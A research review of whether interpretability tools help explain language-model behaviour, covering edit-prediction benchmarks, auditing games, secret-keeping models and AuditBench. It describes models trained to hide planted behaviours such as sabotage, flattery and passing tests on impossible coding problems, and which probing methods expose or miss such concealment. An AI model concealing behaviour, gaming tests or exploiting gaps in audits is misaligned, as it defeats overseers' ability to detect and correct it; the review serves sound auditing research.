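In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and one claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition it had only the transcript and the claim. In the other conditions it could also call one tool up to five times. With the activation oracle, it chose a stretch of the transcript and asked a question about the activations there. With the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), it chose up to 32 tokens per call and received a description of the activation at each. With the sparse autoencoder (SAE), it received the labels of the 15 most active features at each chosen token. All three kinds of tool had previously helped investigators find behaviour that researchers had planted in a model.

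Karvonen and colleagues scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They repeated the test on Gemma with two other predictors to check whether the result was specific to Opus.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
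|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript alone, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The researchers also varied how many calls Opus could make and how many tokens it could read per call. Across these settings, the tools changed Opus's AUROC by −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero.

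They tried hard to find a version of the test in which the tools would help. They rewrote the prompts by hand and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. For short transcripts, they gave Opus the NLA's description of every token at once, so the important one was always included. They also restored the claims that their quality filters had removed. The tools gave no uplift after any of these changes, or when they switched the target model to Qwen3-8B.

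The result was the same when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering. The visible reasoning probably helped the baseline predictor, which scored 0.87, but it was not always a reliable guide to what Qwen had done. In one case, Qwen had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and mentioned the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30.

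A baseline of about 0.81 leaves room for a tool to help, though nobody knows how much, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without running them. Individual cases suggest that Opus could use a good explanation at least sometimes, though this was not checked directly. On `randomNum`, for example, Karvonen and colleagues report that the NLA described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped Opus see that the names were the cause.

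### Why the readings did not help

Most of what the tools returned was already visible in the transcript. The NLA descriptions that Opus read stated the causal link for only 3 (0.6%) of the 479 claims that contained one. The figure rose only to 1.2% when Karvonen and colleagues checked the descriptions of every token in each transcript, so the low rate was not simply a result of where Opus looked.

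Weaker hints were common. A judge model found at least one NLA description supporting the claimed cause for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The frequency of these hints alone predicted whether a claim was true with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for reading the transcript on the same set. Adding the hints to the transcript-based prediction raised its AUROC by 0.001. The hints contained some information, but Opus could already get nearly all of it from the transcript.

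The tools also made some predictions worse. In one transcript, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, the only place the name appeared in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions at this point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity, and so predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, Opus had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

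In other cases, Opus based its predictions on what the descriptions left out. Gemma had recommended MiniLM as the best small model for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. Nothing in the NLA output mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so Opus predicted, correctly, that telling Gemma in the prompt that the chatbot must reply in natural language would not change its recommendation.

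The same inference failed on a prompt with the tabloid headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". Gemma wrote a story about the actor's secret donations to charity. The description at the word "Crew" contained nothing about who had received anything, so Opus concluded that changing "Crew" to "Fans" would make no difference, but the charity story disappeared after the change.

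Overall, all three tools made Opus more inclined to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on claims where it didn't, so the two changes roughly cancelled out. Someone who doesn't find a suspected cause in a tool's output should therefore be slow to rule it out.

Checking how well an NLA reconstructs activations is also not a reliable way to rule out misleading descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which researchers started an NLA's training from deliberately implausible statements about what the model was thinking. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

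The null result covers only tools that read activations without changing them, so it doesn't show whether circuit tracing or activation patching would have explained the same mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the causal link may be visible only in the model's weights or circuits. Or it may be present in the activations but missed by current tools, in which case training the tools on data like CHIVE's might help.

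### Could someone have guessed the cause without the tool?

NLAs might still be useful for generating hypotheses, as their developers recommend, even if they are poor at showing whether a hypothesis is correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published several explanations that NLAs suggested for a model's behavior, including the faulty training data behind Claude's replies in Russian and a rhyme that Claude planned in advance.

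In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the problem and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this. In the fourth case, Opus kept writing 48 as its answer to a problem although its own calculations repeatedly gave 24. The proposed cause was that it had memorised the problem with a wrong answer during training. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had suspected this before they used the NLA, so the idea did not come from the NLA.

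Karvonen and colleagues tested whether these hypotheses could be reached without a tool. They described each of the four behaviours without giving its cause, and asked two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, for their five best guesses at the cause. Each model tried ten times per behaviour. Both models' training data predated the NLA paper, so they could not have read the answers there. The published cause was the first guess in 57 of the 80 attempts. For every combination of model and behaviour, it was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts.

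This seriously challenges the claim that the NLA discovered something, but the test probably overstates the guessers' ability a little. The people who described the behaviours already knew the causes and may have hinted at them in the details they chose. Lindsey and colleagues had also reported the planned rhyme in an earlier Claude model in 2025, before the NLA paper. Opus 4.5 guessed it first in seven of ten attempts and the older Opus 4.1 in only two, which would make sense if the newer model's training data included the finding.

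Someone still has to work out which of the five guesses is right. A tool that picked out the correct one would save effort, but the tools did not help the predictors in CHIVE with a similar task. NLAs may be more useful when nobody has noticed the behaviour yet, for example when researchers scan thousands of transcripts for unusual descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues accept this use but did not test it.

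### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

CHIVE's investigations can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues added a question to the end of a model's own transcript about whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, and trained the model to answer yes or no. They used about 37,000 claims for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for the larger Qwen3.5-397B. The larger model investigated itself, so any improvement did not depend on a stronger model's ideas about its behaviour.

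Both models became much better at predicting the effects of edits in investigations they had not trained on. These included transcripts from PETRI, an automated tool that puts models through scenarios designed to reveal misaligned behaviour. Their AUROC came within 0.03 of the score that Claude Opus 4.8 reached by reading the same transcripts. On the unfiltered claims, they beat Opus by 0.015 and 0.033, mainly on behaviours with vague causes.

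The training also carried over to planted hints, which it had not included. In one test, users described a personal dispute and added their own opinion of who was in the wrong. After giving a verdict that agreed with the user, the model was asked whether its verdict would have been different without the opinion. Qwen3-8B always said yes before training. Afterwards, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of those where it had not. Qwen3.5-397B always said no before training, and afterwards it said yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict.

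A further experiment suggests that the models did not learn to look inside themselves. The researchers trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen, and then both on claims about Llama. In each case, the model from the other family predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target did. The training seems to have taught general facts about how the target behaves, which another model can also learn. Mayne and colleagues had found that a model's own explanations had a small advantage over explanations from other models, so the evidence on self-knowledge is mixed.

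Training could also change a model so much that it learns to describe its old behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) examines this problem for planted hints. Qwen3-8B's explanations matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour when at least about 70% of the training labels agreed with its current behaviour. When only 60% agreed, the explanations matched neither well.

Yes-or-no answers about a proposed edit have little practical use, since anyone with access to the model can run the edit. It would be more useful for the model to name a cause that nobody had thought of, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write full explanations. These helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about edits were often false.

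### Mistakes on benchmarks

A benchmark's answer key makes it easier to tell that a model has made a mistake, but not why. In much of the research on explanations of benchmark answers, researchers have got around this by introducing a cause themselves, such as the hint "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model then changes its answer to B, the hint was the reason, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

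Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that helps another model predict their answers to changed questions. In one setting, the change removed a hint planted in the original question. In the other, a language model wrote related questions, for example by asking for the least instead of the most. Training improved the prediction score by about 35 points in the first setting and about 2 points in the second.

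Karvonen and colleagues cite this gap as evidence that good results with hints may overstate how well a method works in general. That seems right, but the two numbers are not directly comparable. For the general questions, the score was the simulator's accuracy. For the hints, it was

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

so a simulator that always blamed the hint would score 0, as would one that never did. Hase and Potts also kept only those general questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, which made the model's behaviour especially hard to predict.

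Their more detailed results are better evidence that the method doesn't generalise. In the main experiment, the reasoning itself became more informative on only two of the four sets of general questions. On the other two, the simulator improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict, even without its reasoning. There was no improvement on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Training on hints did not carry over to general questions, or vice versa. It barely carried over to hints *against* an answer, where the score rose from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of one. A planted hint is an easy cause to explain because the only uncertainty is whether it affected the answer.

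A model's natural mistakes don't come with a list of possible causes. For example, one question in a mathematics benchmark asks for all positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* whose cubes add up to 2001. The solutions are 10, 10 and 1 in any order. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found all three orders but gave only one in its final answer. The benchmark marked this wrong, as it would have if the model couldn't do the mathematics at all.

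In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) sorted about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models and 35 datasets. A language model compared each wrong answer with the answer key and, where available, correct answers from other models, then described the first major error. It then grouped these descriptions into 17 categories. The most common, at 15.6%, was leaving out something the question required. On three benchmarks known for demanding reasoning or specialist knowledge, about 44% of the errors were not mainly failures of reasoning, and many of these were slips in calculation or counting.

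These categories describe what is wrong with an answer, but not necessarily what caused it. "Gave one solution instead of three" is accurate for the cubes, but it doesn't explain why Gemini dropped the other two. A single mistake can also fit several descriptions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues give the example of a model stating that mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. The model may have had a false belief about mRNA or confused it with a different molecule that does carry amino acids.

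The descriptions were also somewhat unstable. When the researchers reworded the instructions and compared 100 pairs of descriptions, a quarter named different errors. Yet a second model accepted about 91% of the original descriptions as correct, which suggests it would have accepted more than one account of the same mistake. Running edits, as CHIVE does, would be a better way to choose between competing accounts.

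Sometimes the benchmark may be at fault. One question includes a 1931 speech in which Stalin told industrial managers that Russia had suffered "continual beatings" because it was backward. The model must choose the later Soviet decision that the speech most directly supports. DeepSeek-V3 chose the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The answer in the key is the creation of the Warsaw Pact, a military alliance, and ErrorMap attributed the mistake to a misreading of the passage. But Sputnik seems at least as good an answer, because the speech was about catching up.

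This problem is likely to grow as models improve. Karvonen and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B rarely gave the same wrong answer to an MMLU question consistently, and that when it did, the answer key often appeared to be wrong. If the key is wrong, an interpretability tool that produced a convincing account of the model's confusion would be explaining a mistake the model hadn't made.

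## Do interpretability tools help find behaviour that a model has been trained to hide?

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what they planted, whereas a benchmark's answer key can be wrong. They can also train the model not to disclose the behaviour, so that asking about it doesn't work. Such a model stands in for the case that worries people most, in which a model hides a behaviour that nobody knows about.

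Researchers use these models in auditing games. Suppose one group trains our recipe model to recommend a particular brand of flour and to deny having a favourite. They check that it does favour the brand and that it rarely admits this. An investigator, who may be a person or an AI agent, then examines the model for a limited time without being told what the behaviour is. The investigator submits one or more guesses, and a judge who knows the answer decides whether any is right. A tool's uplift is how much more often investigators succeed with it than with chat alone.

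The predictors in CHIVE already knew what the model had done. Investigators in an auditing game usually have to discover this themselves, and in many games they don't have to identify a cause.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to aim for high scores from reward models. A reward model is a separate model that predicts human ratings, and developers use it to score another model's answers during training. Its predictions are sometimes wrong, so a model can learn to give answers that score well but that people don't want.

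Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a version of the game in which the hidden motivation drives dozens of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. To win, an investigator has to work out the motivation behind these behaviours, not just notice one of them, so this version does test whether someone can explain a model's behaviour.

Four teams played the game without knowing the objective, and three found it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, partly credit SAE features that the teams inspected, but SAEs were one of several techniques in use, so the result doesn't show how much they contributed. A team couldn't play again with different tools, because by then it knew the objective.

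AI agents can play the same auditing game repeatedly without remembering earlier attempts. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, agents looked for a model's hidden objective using chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data. In one run, an agent used the interpretability tools to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. Single agents found the hidden objective only 13% of the time and tended to fixate on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

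Anthropic found that interpretability and searching the training data were both key to winning the game. This is some of the best evidence that interpretability tools can help an investigator explain concealed behaviour. However, the researchers developed the agents on the same game, so the agents might do worse on another one. The training data is also an unusually good place to look when someone has deliberately put the behaviour there.

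### Secrets that a model uses but doesn't reveal

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made the task much smaller so they could score thousands of attempts. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that the models had it. "Taboo" models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it. "User gender" models give advice suited to a woman, or in another version a man, while claiming not to know the user's gender. The third kind follows an extra encoded instruction, such as one to reply in Polish, but won't reveal what it was.

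The investigator was a smaller language model that had been told what kind of secret to look for. It read one exchange with the target model and the output of one tool, then got one guess at the word or the gender and five at the encoded instruction.

When the target was answering ordinary requests, the logit lens and SAEs improved the guesses in most settings. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the original model, which had never learned the secret. Those readings helped only with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode, and some made the guesses worse. So the improvement came from the secret, not from having more text to read. Lists of words helped more than written labels for SAE features, probably because each secret was a single, definite thing.

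Direct demands for the secret were harder, because the target often refused without revealing anything. The best method here was prefilling, which requires no access to activations. The investigator writes the opening words of the target's reply, such as "My secret is", and the target continues it. Prefilling and a variant in which the target continues the *user's* message succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and encoded-instruction models. On those models, the white-box tools did better than reading the transcript alone but worse than prefilling. All the methods were largely ineffective on Taboo.

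Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the white-box results were weak because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, in which case the secret may not be in the activations at all. An investigator would have to read the activations while the model is using the secret, which is hard to do without knowing what the secret is.

White-box tools did much better on Taboo in an earlier draft of the paper. The training data for that draft contained no unrelated conversations, which left unusually clear traces of the secret in the activations. The researchers then retrained the models with ten times as many unrelated examples as secret-related ones, and described the earlier results as unrealistic.

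### What activation oracles recovered

Activation oracles did better on the same three tests. Karvonen and colleagues, who developed them, collected activations from the target while it gave replies that didn't reveal the secret, then asked the oracle one direct question about those activations. The oracle scored 59% on the encoded instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box method, and 21% on Taboo, compared with 4%. It also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three tests. The earlier methods used pipelines tuned by hand for each test, whereas the oracle had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model.

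Even so, an oracle that scores 21% is wrong about four times out of five. It usually answers even when its confidence is low, because it wasn't trained to express doubt. An investigator would therefore need another way to check each answer.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a common objection to tools that describe activations in words, which is that they may only reconstruct the text the model was reading and then comment on it ("text inversion"). It applies the same NLA verbalizer to three Taboo models that read the same text but have different secret words. The verbalizer produced three different answers, which it could not have got from the text alone.

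Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with facts instead of secrets. They trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food or sport. On the open models, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the oracle was right 35% of the time. The oracles can evidently recover some knowledge that isn't in the text, but they miss most of it.

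These results are compatible with CHIVE, where Karvonen and colleagues found no uplift from the same kind of tool, because a tool could be good at recovering secrets but poor at finding causes. A secret word is a single item that a model can represent in its activations, whereas CHIVE tests for causal links.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses auditing tasks that come closer to explanation. They test whether NLA descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, that a hint misled the model, or that the model silently made something up. Scores on all the tests improved early in the NLA's training, but long training made some of them worse, so training an NLA for longer doesn't reliably make it more useful to an auditor.

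### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared many more tools on many more behaviours. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, for a total of 56 target models. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in nearly every conversation, while others depend on the context. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

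Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it and half from example conversations. Before they were trained to hide it, the document-trained models admitted to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest. In the first release of the benchmark, the stronger method reduced confessions to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

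The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in all but one condition it had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Each condition had 896 runs, 16 on each model.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
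| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and one of these three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and results from PETRI | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. In text completion, the target continues plain text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, the target writes a message as if it were the user. All three tools were scaffolded, which means that a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, sends them to the target and returns the results. Without scaffolding, none of the three did better than chat alone.

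The researchers didn't test a scaffolded version of ordinary chat, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the unusual ways of prompting and how much from the number and variety of prompts. PETRI, which runs its own long conversations with the target, comes closest to this, but it used stock scenarios, many of them about sabotage, that didn't match most of the planted behaviours.

The researchers tested five white-box tools: the logit lens, SAEs, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On models with weaker concealment training, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for document-trained models but barely changed it for conversation-trained ones (33.5% without the tools and 34.4% with them). On models with stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for conversation-trained ones. Activation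 oracles and a form of steering meant to encourage confessions did best, while SAEs and the logit lens added little on any group.

The success of the black-box tools also depended on the training method. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with weaker concealment training and 82.6% on those with stronger training. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the conversation-trained models. The document-trained models had learned the behaviour from plain text, so they probably reproduced what they had read when asked to continue plain text. On conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

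A tool can help the agent find a specific behaviour more often. One document-trained model expresses scepticism about proposed AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent found this in one of 16 runs. SAEs raised this to eight, because features about AI governance prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion to 15.

None of the white-box tools helped with the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers. But when the model wrote messages as the user, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

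Models with planted behaviours can also pick up unintended ones. In an early version of AuditBench, a mistake in the training data caused some models to continue past the end of their reply and invent the user's response. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts that Sheshadri and colleagues scanned. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

### When the evidence is there and the agent misses it

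Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one of these tests, a judge model that knew the planted behaviour read each tool's output and decided whether it contained strong evidence of that behaviour. Some tools that did well in these tests didn't help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without scaffolding. When it had prefilling, it often chose opening words that the target would probably have produced anyway, which defeats the purpose of prefilling. Scaffolding helped because it took these choices away from the agent.

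Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read PETRI's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. With PETRI, the agent found one model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found another model's strong concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Honesty steering was worse, because it often made the target confess to misbehaviour it didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

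In a third group of cases, the agent saw useful evidence but didn't recognise what it meant. One target writes code that passes the known tests for an impossible problem and presents it as a full solution. The SAE returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never tried the kind of task that would have exposed the behaviour.

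Blaming the agent for this last failure seems a little unfair. Someone who knows that the model cheats on tests will see why a feature about programming problems matters, but someone who doesn't know has only a long list of features, most of which mean nothing. For the same reason, a judge who knows the answer will tend to overrate a tool. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than coming up with the behaviour, and they used these tests mainly to improve the tools before the agent runs, which take more resources.

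They expect that more capable agents may need less scaffolding, and much stronger models than Claude Haiku 4.5 were available by late 2026. But a better agent may not be enough. The tools in CHIVE didn't help the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, although the task there was different.

### How much prompting explains

In the secret-keeping tests and AuditBench, good black-box methods found most of what the white-box tools found, and often more. But the comparison in AuditBench was uneven. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle returned fixed results from 50 generic prompts, and the agent couldn't choose other prompts or ask the oracle its own questions. The scaffolded tools, by contrast, accepted hints from the agent and could produce 100 new examples at a time. Fixed prompts can miss hidden behaviour. If a model favours Russia only when it discusses policy, its activations may contain nothing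 about Russia when someone asks about its goals. Cywiński and colleagues had the same difficulty with refusals. AuditBench is therefore a fair test of these particular tools, but it probably underestimates what an investigator could learn by reading activations at well-chosen moments.

The black-box methods are also limited, because they often rely on gaps in the concealment. Cywiński and colleagues tried user sampling because a model may learn to keep a secret only when it speaks as the assistant. In AuditBench, the stronger concealment training took only four points off scaffolded text completion on document-trained models, but the white-box tools went from helping to hurting. It isn't clear why. One might hope that white-box tools would become more useful as a model got better at keeping quiet, because it can't refuse to have its activations read.

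A similar pattern appears in models that weren't trained to conceal anything. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases in models that answer medical questions, such as a tendency to choose lower doses for Asian patients. They trained the models only on which answer to pick, not on their written reasoning. An AI auditor then investigated 163 of these models. Its success with black-box access closely tracked how often a model's reasoning openly used the bias (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings). The auditor found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three white-box tools helped with race, but steering made the results worse for age.

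In both studies, the white-box tools helped most on targets that were already among the easier ones. This is a serious limitation because people hope to use these tools on models that conceal things well. The main contrary evidence is Anthropic's replay of the hidden-objective game and the activation oracles' results on secrets.

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent works on that assumption, so the benchmark does not penalise false alarms about models with nothing to hide. A tool like honesty steering, which produces false confessions, could do more damage in a real audit, where the model may have no hidden behaviour.

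In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't accuse either of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate how often such an audit would accuse a harmless model.

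## Does success on planted behaviour carry over to behaviour that arose naturally?

Suppose an interpretability tool helps an investigator discover that our recipe model favours one brand of flour. Researchers planted that preference, so they already knew about it. The result matters only if the tool would also help with behaviour that nobody planted, and there are two reasons to doubt this. First, the right prompts might have revealed the preference, in which case looking inside the model added nothing. Second, the training that planted the preference might have changed the model in ways that ordinary training doesn't, in which case the tool would find nothing similar in a normal model.

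### When asking would have worked

A white-box tool can seem to help when it only uncovers what prompting would have uncovered anyway. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and build a benchmark to control for it. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. The decisions are whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Every input lists ten details, and each rule depends on one to four of them.

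Zhong and colleagues also controlled how the models explained their decisions. Some models learned to give their true reasons, some to give false ones, and some only to answer yes or no. The team trained 20 models for each combination of the 3 decisions, 4 rule sizes and 3 types of explanation, for a total of 720.

In Zhong and colleagues' example, the model answers yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70 out of 100. Given a request that meets all three conditions, a faithful model answers yes and cites them. A misleading model also answers yes but cites an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score, none of which affects its decision. A model from the third group answers yes, and when given "yes, because" to continue, it often adds nothing.

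The investigator, GPT-5.1, receives ten inputs with the target model's answers. In most conditions it also receives the output of one tool, run on the same ten inputs. It proposes a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 new inputs. The score is the share of new inputs on which the proposed rule gives the same answer as the target model. An investigator that identified oversight and logging but missed risk would lose points on the low-risk requests.

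| What the investigator saw besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's continuation of "yes, because" or "no, because" | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP, a refined form of gradient attribution | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
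| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The confounder is easiest to see in the middle column. RelP raised accuracy from 73.0% with the examples alone to 79.4%, but asking the model for its own explanation raised it to 81.8%. If the examples alone were the only baseline, RelP would look like a clear success.

When the model's explanation was missing or false, the two gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 percentage points to the score from the examples alone. This is evidence that looking inside a model can help in such cases. The logit lens, SAE and circuit tracing never added more than half a point in any column, and often lowered the score slightly.

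The gradient methods were better at showing which details mattered than at recovering the whole rule. Zhong and colleagues also scored the details named in each guessed rule using F1, which penalises both missing and wrong details. On models without explanations, RelP raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. Recovering the rule takes more than knowing the right details, because a rule that uses *d* details contains 2^*d* − 1 separate tests. A four-detail rule contains 15, too many for ten examples to determine. On four-detail rules, no method predicted more than 61% of the answers.

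### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on the gain from any white-box tool. Let *D* be the ten examples, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. Let Acc* be the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets. Then

Acc*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ × *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

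The conditional mutual information, *I*, measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. It is measured in nats; learning the result of a fair coin toss gives about 0.69 nats. If a tool supplies 0.005 nats, the gain is at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If the explanation already settles the answer, *I* is zero, so no tool can help.

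The proof uses the fact that the best predictor always picks the more likely answer, so if the probability of a yes is *p*, it is right with probability ½ + |*p* − ½|. The tool's output changes *p*, and accuracy can't rise by more than the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then bounds the average change in terms of the mutual information.

Suppose *p* is 0.6, and the tool's output moves it to 0.9 in 40% of cases and to 0.4 in the other 60%. Accuracy rises from 60% to 72%, a gain of 12 points, while *p* moves by 24 points on average. The output supplies about 0.139 nats of information, so the formula's upper bound on the gain is about 26 points.

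As the example suggests, the bound is loose. Less than 1% of the information in a coin toss is enough to allow a gain of 5 points, so the bound rarely rules out much unless the explanation is nearly complete. It also applies only to a perfect predictor. A real investigator may gain more than the bound allows, because a tool can reveal something they should have worked out from the examples.

The results show some sign of this. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that generates 200,000 possible rules, keeps those that fit the ten examples, and takes a vote among them. It uses nothing from inside the model, but it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns. The last score is better than plain gradient attribution and almost level with RelP. The comparison is a little unfair, because the program has the form of the rules built in and GPT-5.1 wasn't given it. Still, part of the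 improvement from the gradient methods may have come from making up for GPT-5.1's imperfect use of the examples.

### Why only the gradient methods helped

Gradient attribution measures how sensitive the model's preference for yes over no is to each part of the input. The logit lens and SAEs mostly show what the model represents while it reads. Zhong and colleagues compared the scores that several tools gave to five details in 80 of the car-buying models. For RelP, the identity of the detail (colour or brand, say) explained 3% of the variation in scores, and whether the detail belonged to the rule explained a further 56%. For the logit lens, the figures were 47% and 2%.

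One model answers yes to every used car and no to every new one. On an advertisement for a used BMW, RelP gave the car's condition the highest score, 7.85, but the irrelevant price scored nearly as high, at 6.82. The SAE returned features for car brands, car models and descriptions of condition. Those features are active whenever the model processes text about a used BMW, whether or not the condition affects its decision, so an investigator learns little from them beyond what is already in the advertisement.

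Pando suits attribution unusually well because every input consists of ten named details and attribution gives each one a score. Real prompts aren't divided this way. Sensitivity to causes also wasn't enough by itself. Selecting SAE features by their gradients didn't help Zhong and colleagues, and circuit tracing produced so much output that they had to cut it to about 200,000 tokens.

The failure of the logit lens may partly reflect how Wang and colleagues trained the models. They examined 80 of the car-buying models without explanations and found that training them to give one-word answers had damaged their ordinary conversation. A judge could also tell their written reasoning on maths problems from the original model's about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Wang and colleagues then retrained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a method called direct preference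 optimisation (DPO), which undid much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but some of the silent models may give no reasons because training left them unable to, which would make them poor stand-ins for a capable model that does not state its reasons.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on data about that one behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Is Different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) describes how Slocum planted false facts in models to create a test for auditors. The models brought up the facts in conversations barely related to them. A logit-lens analysis found the facts in the activations even before anyone had asked a relevant question, which made the test too easy.

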